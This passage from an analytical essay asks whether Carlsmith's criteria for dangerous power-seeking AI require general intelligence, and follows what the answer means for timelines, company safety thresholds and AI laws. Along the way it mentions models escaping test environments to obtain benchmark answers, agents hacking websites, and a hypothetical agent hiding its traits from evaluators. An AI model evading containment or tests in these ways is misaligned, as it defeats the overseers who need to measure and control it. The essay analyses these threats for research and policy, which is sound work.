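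Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so the same computing power achieves about three times as much after one year and 100,000 times as much after ten. A leading company had a few hundred researchers, and he estimated that by 2027 there might be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million. If this roughly millionfold increase in effort made progress only ten times as fast, ten years of algorithmic improvement would take one year. The resulting systems would then solve robotics and speed up the rest of science and technology.

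Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a similar possibility, in which better software makes AI systems dramatically more capable on existing hardware. This progress could be especially fast because it wouldn't require building new chip factories first.

Aschenbrenner considered limited computing power the most important obstacle, because 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same machines to test their ideas. He expected them to use those machines at least ten times as well as human researchers do, by avoiding mistakes and choosing better experiments. He also reported an objection from James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra researchers are so valuable.

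Another obstacle is the part of the job that is hard to automate. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their usual speed, research would go only about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do at least 90% of the work. Aschenbrenner conceded that the last 10% might be particularly hard to automate, but thought this would probably cause a delay of only a couple of years.

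In METR's November 2026 tests, models improved rapidly in abilities relevant to AI research but did less well on tasks that required judgement. Much of the work on making algorithms more efficient suits the models' strengths, because a computer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper. Choosing which experiments to run with scarce computing time takes more judgement, and Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain depends partly on AI systems doing this better than people. The results make rapid automation of a large part of AI research plausible, but they don't yet show that the rest will follow quickly.

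An AI system that excels at AI research might still be unable to develop every other skill needed to disempower humanity. Carlsmith notes that improvement can require data and real-world trial and error as well as computing power, and that feedback loops in AI development can fade out instead of exploding. A system could practise hacking millions of times a day in simulated networks, but it couldn't practise governing a country that way. It would also need its successors to share its objectives, and its own makers had failed to solve that problem when they built it. Its successors might take power for themselves, which would be no better for humanity but would give the system a reason to hesitate before building them.

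It is also unclear how much power greater intelligence would bring. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brain size had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. A participant in the same discussion attributed most of humanity's power to the knowledge that cultures have accumulated over the last 20,000 years, during which human intelligence hardly changed. On that view, an AI would need access to a civilisation's knowledge and equipment as well as a better mind, though a system trained on most of what people have written already has part of that knowledge.

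If the AI research route works, a system doesn't have to be competent at many things already to start on a path to disempowering humanity. Broad competence may still be necessary by the end, since the route is dangerous because it produces the missing skills. Bostrom's AI acquires them before it moves against people, and Aschenbrenner's automated researchers are AGIs from the beginning.

If general intelligence means the ability to learn, a system skilled only at research may already have it, because it could use research to give itself almost any other skill. But if it builds separate programs for persuasion, engineering and strategy and never gains those skills itself, it remains a specialist, and the broad competence belongs to the collection of programs it built.

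## What the answer changes for timelines

A system that excels only at AI research could arrive years before one that can do every job, so anyone forecasting when the first dangerous AI will arrive has to decide which kind of system to forecast. That decision affects the first premise of Carlsmith's argument, that people will be able to build and afford APS systems by 2070.

### The forecasts behind the 65%

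Carlsmith gave the premise 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under about 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". He based the figure mainly on his own view of where AI was heading, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. The forecasts he cited alongside it were for other milestones, such as AGI and the transformative AI in Cotra's model, meaning AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

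These AGI forecasts can reasonably serve as a rough minimum for the chance of APS systems by 2070. If machines can do every task better than people, then some machine can hack, persuade or do research better than people, and developers could probably make it plan. The chance could be much higher if specialised systems can meet the criteria, because such systems might arrive decades before AGI, or in a future where AGI never arrives. Carlsmith's 65% is about the same as Cotra's figure, which suggests that he added little for that possibility, though he doesn't say how he weighed it.

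The survey he cited shows how sensitive these numbers are to wording. The experts' median probability that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2066 was more than 30%, but their median for the "full automation of labor" by the same year was only 3% or 10%. Machines that beat human workers at every task would presumably take over nearly all labour before long, so the answers should have been much closer.

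Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own forecasts, and even a different milestone. Each of his premises assumes the ones before it, so a reader who replaces APS systems with AGI has to judge the other five premises for AGI as well.

### What the reviewers were judging

Twelve reviewers of the report gave a probability for the first premise, and eleven of them gave a separate one for the fifth:

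| Reviewer | APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | Disempowerment, given the earlier premises | Comments on dates or definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 75% | Expected slower progress |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 20% | Expected slower progress |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 30% | Expected slower progress |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 80% | Asked what strategic awareness is |
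| Neel Nanda | 65% | 64% | Wanted more discussion of dates |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 50% | |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.5% | Asked how much strategic awareness has to cover |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 95% | Gave a median date of 2030 |
| Nate Soares | 85% | No separate figure | Expected faster progress |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 90% | |
| Anonymous academic | More than 99% | Far below 1% | Hesitated over the definition of APS systems |

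The median for the first premise is 70%, close to Carlsmith's own figure, but the answers run from 10% to more than 99%. Different views about the speed of research could explain some of that range, and so could different ideas of what an APS system is. Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely tied to understanding how to build an APS system at all, which makes such systems sound far off. The anonymous academic thought APS systems were practically certain but would almost certainly not disempower anyone, which makes sense if a fairly weak system can count as one.

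If the reviewers disagreed mostly because they defined APS systems differently, those with a high estimate for the first premise should tend to have a low one for the fifth, because a system that is easy to build should be less of a threat. Wallace, Thorstad and the academic fit that pattern. But Kokotajlo and the software engineer thought APS systems were both likely and very dangerous, and Aschenbrenner doubted both. Across the eleven reviewers who gave both estimates, the rank correlation is only about 0.1. A general tendency to worry about AI would raise both estimates and might hide the effect of definitions, and eleven people are too few to separate the two. Still, at least three reviewers gave a number for APS systems while asking for a clearer definition or hesitating over the existing one.

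### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises, in order:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises, including those in which a non-APS system seeks power. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The changes below are small by comparison and are useful only for showing how the premises depend on one another.

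Suppose a reader decides that the criteria don't require general intelligence and that APS systems are therefore certain by 2070. The total rises, but only if the reader leaves the fifth premise alone:

| Assumption | First premise | Fifth premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| APS systems are certain | 100% | 40% | 7.9% |
| APS systems are certain, but half as likely to disempower humanity | 100% | 20% | 4.0% |

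A reason for lowering the fifth premise is that people can resist a specialist in fields where it is weak. Halving it is arbitrary, though, and a more careful calculation would separate two kinds of future. Suppose specialised APS systems are certain by 2070, while broadly able ones have a 65% chance of arriving by then and would disempower humanity with Carlsmith's probability of 40%. Let $x$ be the probability that specialised systems would do so if no broadly able ones existed. With the other premises unchanged, the fifth becomes

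$$0.65 \times 0.40 + 0.35\,x$$

If specialists can never disempower humanity alone, $x$ is 0, the fifth premise falls to 26%, and the total is again 5.1%, because the requirement for breadth has only moved from the first premise to the fifth. If $x$ is 10%, the total is 5.8%, and it reaches 7.9% only if specialists are as likely to succeed as generalists. A looser definition of APS systems therefore raises the total only to the extent that the additional systems it covers could disempower humanity themselves.

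The second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems, might also change. Carlsmith gave it 80%, partly because modular or highly specialised systems might meet people's needs without together amounting to an APS system. A reader who counts more of those systems as APS systems has reason to give the premise more than 80%. If the first two premises were both at 100% and the rest were unchanged, the overall probability would be 9.9%.

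The date when APS systems first appear also affects the later premises. If they appeared in 2026, they would have 44 years to cause a catastrophe by 2070, but if they appeared in 2060, they would have only ten. An earlier start would also give people more time to learn from early failures, so it could raise or lower the probability of catastrophe by 2070.

### Whether the models of late 2026 qualify

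Assigning the first premise a probability of 100% makes sense if systems that meet Carlsmith's criteria already exist. On a literal reading of those criteria, the best models of late 2026 come close and may well qualify.

**Advanced capability.** Mathematics provides the clearest examples of superhuman performance. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A proof gives an AI little power by itself, but hacking gives it more, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was already strong at hacking in the spring.

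AI research might bring the most power, and models now do a good deal of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

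But Carlsmith's definition requires a system to automate its tasks almost fully. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is a very fast rise, but Claude still did not lead nearly three-quarters of the work. The models are also weak at tasks that need judgement, which counts against their meeting the definition.

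Whether the models meet this criterion therefore depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Proving a stated theorem is one task, and deciding which theorems are worth proving is another. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Anyone who concludes from this that the models lack advanced capability is requiring them to do all the work of a profession, including the parts that take judgement. Carlsmith wrote only of "some set of tasks", so this adds a requirement for breadth, at least within one field.

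The case is stronger for agentic planning, because even a plan for a single action meets the definition. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have accepted it as a warning sign if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites in pursuit of their goals. He thinks such warning signs have now appeared, and he complains that people keep moving the test to whatever AI hasn't done yet.

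The main counterevidence concerns the length of tasks that models can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, a model with a projected horizon of ten hours would manage messy real work that takes a person about 15 to 18 minutes. This limit matters a great deal for automating jobs, but a plan of that length still counts as planning unless the criterion also requires a minimum length or a lasting objective, and Carlsmith deliberately required neither.

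The evidence is least direct for strategic awareness. A current language model can presumably answer Carlsmith's test questions, about extra computing power and resisting shutdown, as well as most people can, but to meet the criterion it would also have to use that knowledge in its own plans. The models that escaped from tests provide some evidence of this, because an agent that leaves its test environment to get something useful has apparently worked out that outside access would help. But getting the answers to a benchmark is a very small gain in power, and an agent could plan for it without understanding companies or governments.

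There is also older evidence that models handle practical affairs badly. In its survey of experts, UK AISI cites an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine for Anthropic and failed to make a profit. That model predates those of late 2026, and some of the other limits in the survey soon became outdated. For example, most of the experts named a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming, but that was before the mathematical results of 2026.

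A more lasting objection is that the models don't learn on the job. Some of UK AISI's experts thought AGI would be impossible unless models kept improving after release. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. That is a good reason to deny that GPT-6 is AGI, but not to deny that it is an APS system, since Carlsmith states that a planner need not be able to learn while in use. Anyone who denies that GPT-6 is an APS system for this reason has added general intelligence, in the sense of an ability to learn, to the definition.

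A critic could also deny that the models meet the criteria without requiring broader abilities. The critic might require fewer mistakes, which is a matter of performance, or doubt that the models' knowledge of power influences their plans. The second doubt is about whether the models meet the criterion as Carlsmith wrote it, and experiments could settle it. A tester could give an agent a long task on which money, access or allies would help, vary the agent's chance of getting them, and see whether its plans changed.

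Meeting the criteria would not make these models catastrophically dangerous, and current assessments don't suggest that they are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but also calls it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reader who assigns the first premise a probability of 100% because of such models would have to judge the later premises for the same models.

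### Current forecasts by threshold

Forecasters in 2026 define their thresholds more precisely than the sources Carlsmith had in 2021, so it is easier to see how much the choice of threshold matters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong, uses three:

- An **Automated Coder** is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
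- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work.

The first two can be quite specialised, while the last is general by almost any definition. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a date for the first.

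A much larger panel forecast when AI would reach a broad threshold in a survey held in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. By contrast, Carlsmith's advanced capability requires a system to beat the best people, but at very few things. In November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their dates on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

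| Threshold | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably during 2027 |
| AI as good as the best people at AI research | Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
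| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 |
| AGI, as the panel defined it | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts gave a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065 if it arrived this century. Multiplying the two gives about 60% by 2065, close to Carlsmith's 65% by 2070. So a reader in 2026 who still took a probability for APS systems from AGI forecasts could get almost the same number as in 2021, even if systems that meet the literal criteria were already on sale.

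The same experts gave a median of 2030 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks which take a person eight hours, twenty years earlier than their median for AGI. Even 2030 already looks late. During the survey, METR measured Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that horizon doubled every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original measurements, it would pass eight hours in under six months.

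Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, by a small margin. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though a weaker one for thresholds that depend on judgement or learning, where the models have lagged.

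The short forecasts also have weaknesses. METR's estimate was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues when they brought their dates forward, and outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence behind it. Their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration from AI by November 2026, and they acknowledged that they couldn't yet explain why their model had been wrong. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one year after a single new model impressed him.

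Much of the disagreement is about how far success at measurable tasks will carry over to everything else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that people who expect the same benchmark results can still have very different timelines, because some trust benchmarks less than others do as a guide to human-level AI. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

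Patel thinks AI research may need less of the missing judgement than other work. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as solve problems, while AI companies mainly want improvements they can measure. A persistent system that tried huge numbers of ideas and combined results from neighbouring fields could be very valuable to these companies even if it never proposed a deep theory.

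Automated research could then help AI reach the broader thresholds sooner. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is. Kokotajlo thinks such an explosion will more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

If Kokotajlo is right, a specialised AI researcher might precede general AI by only a year or so, and whether the criteria presuppose general intelligence would make little difference to timelines. If Erdil's median is right, more than a decade could pass between the first systems that literally meet Carlsmith's criteria and the full automation of work. An AGI forecast would then be a poor guide to when APS systems arrive, and companies and governments would have to decide how to treat capable planners that still couldn't do most jobs.

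## What the answer changes for threat models, safety thresholds and laws

A safety rule for capable planners that can't yet do most jobs needs a trigger, and the three views imply different ones. If the criteria presuppose general intelligence, regulators should watch for a single agent with a wide range of skills and can mostly leave specialised programs alone. If a specialised planner can be dangerous, testers should measure each skill that brings power and check whether the system uses it to carry out its own plans. If several systems and people can hold the abilities between them, inspectors would have to examine what the systems pass to one another and who gives the orders, as well as testing each model.

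### Conditions for going rogue

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* is a more detailed guide to what to look for than his original criteria. In it, Carlsmith lists conditions for an AI to "go rogue", which means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Four are about agency, two about motivation and one about incentives:

- The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
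- A process of planning drives what it does in the case at hand.
- It is consistent enough over time to finish a plan instead of abandoning it.
- It considers at least one plan that involves going rogue, so its model of the world has to show how it could get power and what the power would be good for.
- It cares, at least a little, about what its actions bring about in the world.
- It cares about a long enough period for it to gain the power and then use it.
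- Going rogue is its best option overall, judged by its own motives.

None of these conditions specifies how many things a system must do well. Advanced capability is no longer a separate condition either, and matters mainly because it affects the system's chances of success. When Carlsmith discusses whether developers will build such systems, he does expect effective planners that are smarter than people to have "the broad capability" of understanding paths to power and searching through many creative plans. "Broad" might refer to breadth of knowledge here, or it might just mean the capability in general terms.

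Under the condition about time, a system's job can matter more than its range of abilities. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help, while an agent with five years to grow a company has plenty. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short enough that even a very competent agent would have little reason to seek power on a large scale.

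Breadth has an indirect effect through the condition about incentives, because a system with many skills is more likely to have a route to its goal that it doesn't mind taking. Shulman's model, described earlier, compares the value of success, failure and cooperation. Carlsmith separates what the AI would gain from what it would have to do to get it. Suppose that success is worth 100 to an AI, failure 0 and cooperation 40. It will go rogue only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If its only route is to break into hospital computers, and it dislikes this enough to take 50 off the value of success, it needs a chance above 80%. If it could reach the same goal by persuasion, which it dislikes by only 5, it would need a chance above about 42%.

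Carlsmith similarly observes that the classic arguments for AI risk imagine a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily by many different methods. Such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure, and it can avoid any method it finds objectionable. An AI specialised in hacking has neither advantage, so its makers might be able to stop it by closing its one route or giving it a strong aversion to using that route. Carlsmith calls these approaches option control and motivation control, and thinks people have paid too little attention to combining moderate amounts of both.

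Carlsmith also describes a wider danger, in which people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. This could happen even if no single system could take over alone, for example in a country where one specialised system runs the banks, another the power stations and a third the army. He adds that when developers build an agent out of modules, his discussion applies to the agent as a whole, so an inspector using his conditions would have to examine more than the individual modules.

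### Rules triggered by a single ability

The largest AI companies have mostly written their safety policies around specific abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. For each, a model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation. Anthropic has thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research.

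These thresholds resemble Carlsmith's advanced capability criterion because a model can meet them with one skill, even if it is very bad at everything else. Most of them don't require planning, since much of their purpose is to stop people from misusing a model. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous when a malicious person uses it, even if it has no aims of its own.

Google DeepMind's policy also has levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning, which come closer to Carlsmith's other two criteria. A model reaches the lower level if it understands its situation and can act stealthily well enough that the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. This level doesn't require breadth either, but it is mostly about situational awareness, so a model might reach it without being strategically aware.

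Thresholds for separate abilities can miss a system that is fairly good at all of them. In the invented eight-step plan, the generalist was worse than the specialist at the specialist's two best skills but about 28 times as likely to succeed. If a company set its thresholds between the two levels of skill, it would put safeguards on the specialist and release the generalist without them. Company policies also bind only the companies that adopt them, so a security firm that built its own hacking agent could ignore all three policies.

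Such thresholds also cover some useful systems. A program that finds flaws in its owner's software needs much the same capabilities as one that attacks other people's software, and the chemistry a program uses to design medicines may be enough to design poisons. Companies can keep some of the benefits of these systems by restricting who uses a model instead of withholding it from everyone.

### Generality as the trigger

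The European Union's AI Act uses a model's breadth to decide whether some of its rules apply. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition depends on performance, so a model that can't learn anything after training still qualifies. Providers of these models have duties such as documenting them, and further duties, including testing for serious risks, if a model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

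Breadth is hard to measure, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines make exceptions for models that meet this test but do only one narrow thing, such as transcribing speech.

The Act applies the term "systemic risk" only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model can't fall into that category, however dangerous it is. The Act does regulate some narrow systems by their use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, but a program built to break into networks doesn't fit easily into a list of ordinary commercial uses.

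This gap is serious only if somebody builds a truly specialised planner. The evidence on today's agents suggests that a company wanting a hacking agent will probably start with a large language model, which is already in the general-purpose category. If the causal link between breadth and planning holds, regulators can catch most dangerous planners by watching general models, even though the criteria don't entail general intelligence. This approach would begin to miss dangerous planners if developers found a cheap way to train them on narrow data.

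The category also includes many models that pose little danger. A model that writes passable letters, recipes and computer code may have taken more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and still be unable to plan anything. Including such models is easier to accept than it would be if the rule were a ban, because the basic duties are fairly light.

### Rules that combine several properties

An alternative is to regulate a system only if it has several worrying properties at once. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the AI-risk campaign nonprofit Future of Life Institute, contains such a proposal. Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. The more of these properties a system had to a high degree, the stricter the requirements would be, and the makers of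 a system with all three would face the heaviest legal liability. He would also cap computing power at $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running a system.

Of Aguirre's three properties, intelligence roughly corresponds to Carlsmith's advanced capability and autonomy to planning, but the third is generality, where Carlsmith has strategic awareness. Carlsmith therefore counts a specialised planner that understands power as an APS system, while Aguirre places it below the strictest level. Choosing generality makes sense for someone who thinks permanent disempowerment takes many kinds of ability, or who wants a property that testers can measure more easily than an agent's understanding of power.

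*AI Systems of Concern* (Kayla Matteucci and colleagues, 2023) is closer to Carlsmith's view. It groups agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning under the name "Property X", and argues that systems with a lot of it become hard to control as their capabilities grow. Generality isn't part of the definition. Matteucci and colleagues thought that most AI systems of the time had little of Property X, and that developers could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems designed to keep it low. Carlsmith still thought in 2025 that systems without dangerous agency could probably do a lot of useful mental work. But developers have moved towards agents, because customers want systems that can finish long tasks alone.

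A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a government programme for testing advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that can operate alone for long periods, match or exceed human thinking across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. That description includes breadth. But the bill's text, as published by Congress.wiki, would also have the programme help Congress determine whether AI systems could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, which a tester could investigate for a specialised system too.

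### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A more drastic bill followed in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

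The definition by human performance requires breadth but not planning, so a machine that only answered questions could meet it. The definition by disempowerment requires planning and a great deal of capability but doesn't mention breadth. Whether a specialised system could meet it depends on how many kinds of ability it takes to disempower humanity, which is a factual question. The sponsors don't have to answer that question in advance, because the definition would cover such a specialised system if one turned out to be possible. However, a regulator would have to judge whether a system could do something that no system has ever done.

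The sponsors seem to have narrowed the bill's performance-based definition during drafting. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system as good as an ordinary professional in many fields might have met that definition, but the later requirement to beat people in most fields is stricter.

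The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, explains that these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system that displays even one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting around restrictions and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

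None of these five traits requires breadth, and most don't require planning, although deception and hacking are more useful to a system that plans. The bill treats each trait as sufficient for a ban, so it covers many more systems than it would if it required a combination of traits. Carlsmith's conditions, by contrast, must all hold at once for a system to go rogue in the way he describes.

Current models probably have at least one of the traits. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research for building smarter AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, cites a September report by OpenAI that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. A court would have to decide whether this, or Claude's lead role in about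 a quarter of Anthropic's research work, amounts to a capacity to automate the process.

This uncertainty matters because violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A separate part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But a small model that designs proteins for new drugs could avoid the pause and still be illegal if it could also help someone design a biological weapon.

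*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A single ability would trigger that rule. It could make sense even to someone who thinks disempowerment requires breadth, if they worry that a system skilled only at AI research might produce all the other skills later. The present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

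### Scoring generality separately

Regulators could also measure several properties separately and decide afterwards which combinations matter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions:

- **Autonomy** is how far an agent can act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can affect its environment.
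- **Goal complexity** is how complicated the goals are that it can pursue.
- **Generality** is how wide a range of tasks and settings it can work in.

Each dimension has its own scale. An agent at the bottom of the autonomy scale, for example, can act only as the person in charge dictates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the scales to profile AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 and a version of Claude with access to tools. They warn that without such gradations, a rule may apply the same standard to very different agents, creating needless barriers in some places and dangerous gaps in others.

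Separate scores make it possible to describe a system as both highly autonomous and very narrow, which a single scale from "narrow AI" to "AGI" can't do. But none of the four dimensions measures an agent's understanding of power, which Carlsmith considers essential. Two agents could have the same profile even if only one knew that its owners could switch it off.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) does not treat generality as part of being an agent. It uses five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. A program that did one job could in principle score highly on all five. But the list includes learning, which is what some people mean by general intelligence. The hypothetical network program that cannot learn would score lower on that dimension, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would score it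 lower for its narrow range.

### Three imagined systems

Three hypothetical systems show how these rules differ. The first is the specialised cyber agent from the earlier example, trained with $10^{24}$ operations. The second is a broad model that answers questions better than human experts in most fields, including AI research and biology, but has no tools and pursues no goals. The third is a broad autonomous agent with the same knowledge as the second, plus tools and long-term goals. Training each broad system took $10^{26}$ operations.

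| Rule | Specialised cyber agent | Broad model that only answers questions | Broad autonomous agent | A harmless system the rule might catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds for single abilities | Caught, if its maker has such a policy | Caught, if it gives enough help with weapons or research | Caught | A program that finds flaws in its owner's software |
| EU category of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Missed | Caught | Caught | A large chatbot with no dangerous skills |
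| Aguirre's strictest level | Missed, for lack of generality | Missed, for lack of autonomy | Caught | A trustworthy general office assistant |
| Property X together with high capability | Caught | Missed | Caught | A long-term planner with harmless goals |
| US ban: better than people in most domains | Missed | Caught | Caught | A reference tool that only answers questions |
| US ban: able to disempower humanity | Missed, unless hacking alone is enough | Missed, because it can't carry out a plan | Caught, if it is capable enough | Probably very few |
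| US ban: any one precursor trait | Caught, for hacking | Probably caught, for help with weapons or research | Caught | A drug-design program |
| US pause: $10^{25}$ operations or more | Missed | Caught | Caught | A very large weather model |

Every rule covers the broad autonomous agent if it is capable enough, so the choice between rules matters mostly for the other two systems. Several rules miss the cyber agent, which should concern anyone worried about a trillion dollars of damage, because many copies of that specialised agent might cause it. Someone who thinks only general agents can take over has little reason to mind the gap.

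The question-answering model is harder to classify. It doesn't meet Carlsmith's conditions, because it doesn't act on plans of its own, so a rule aimed only at power-seeking should not cover it. But someone might turn it into something close to the broad autonomous agent by connecting it to tools and giving it a goal. A regulator that exempts such models because they lack autonomy has to keep checking what people connect to them, which nobody can do reliably once the developer has published the weights. The phrase about easy modification in the sponsors' earlier summary addresses a similar problem, but for breadth and performance rather than autonomy.

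The number of traits a rule requires also affects how many mistakes it makes. Suppose that a regulator has a separate test for each trait, and that each test wrongly flags 5% of the systems that lack the trait. If the errors are independent, a rule that bans any system with one of six traits will wrongly flag

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

of the systems that have none of them. A rule that requires three traits together will wrongly flag only about one such system in 8,000. But suppose each test also misses 10% of the systems that do have the trait. The rule requiring all three will then miss

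$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

of the systems that have all three. The errors may not be independent, of course. An agent that recognised the tests could hide every trait at once, and it would escape either rule.

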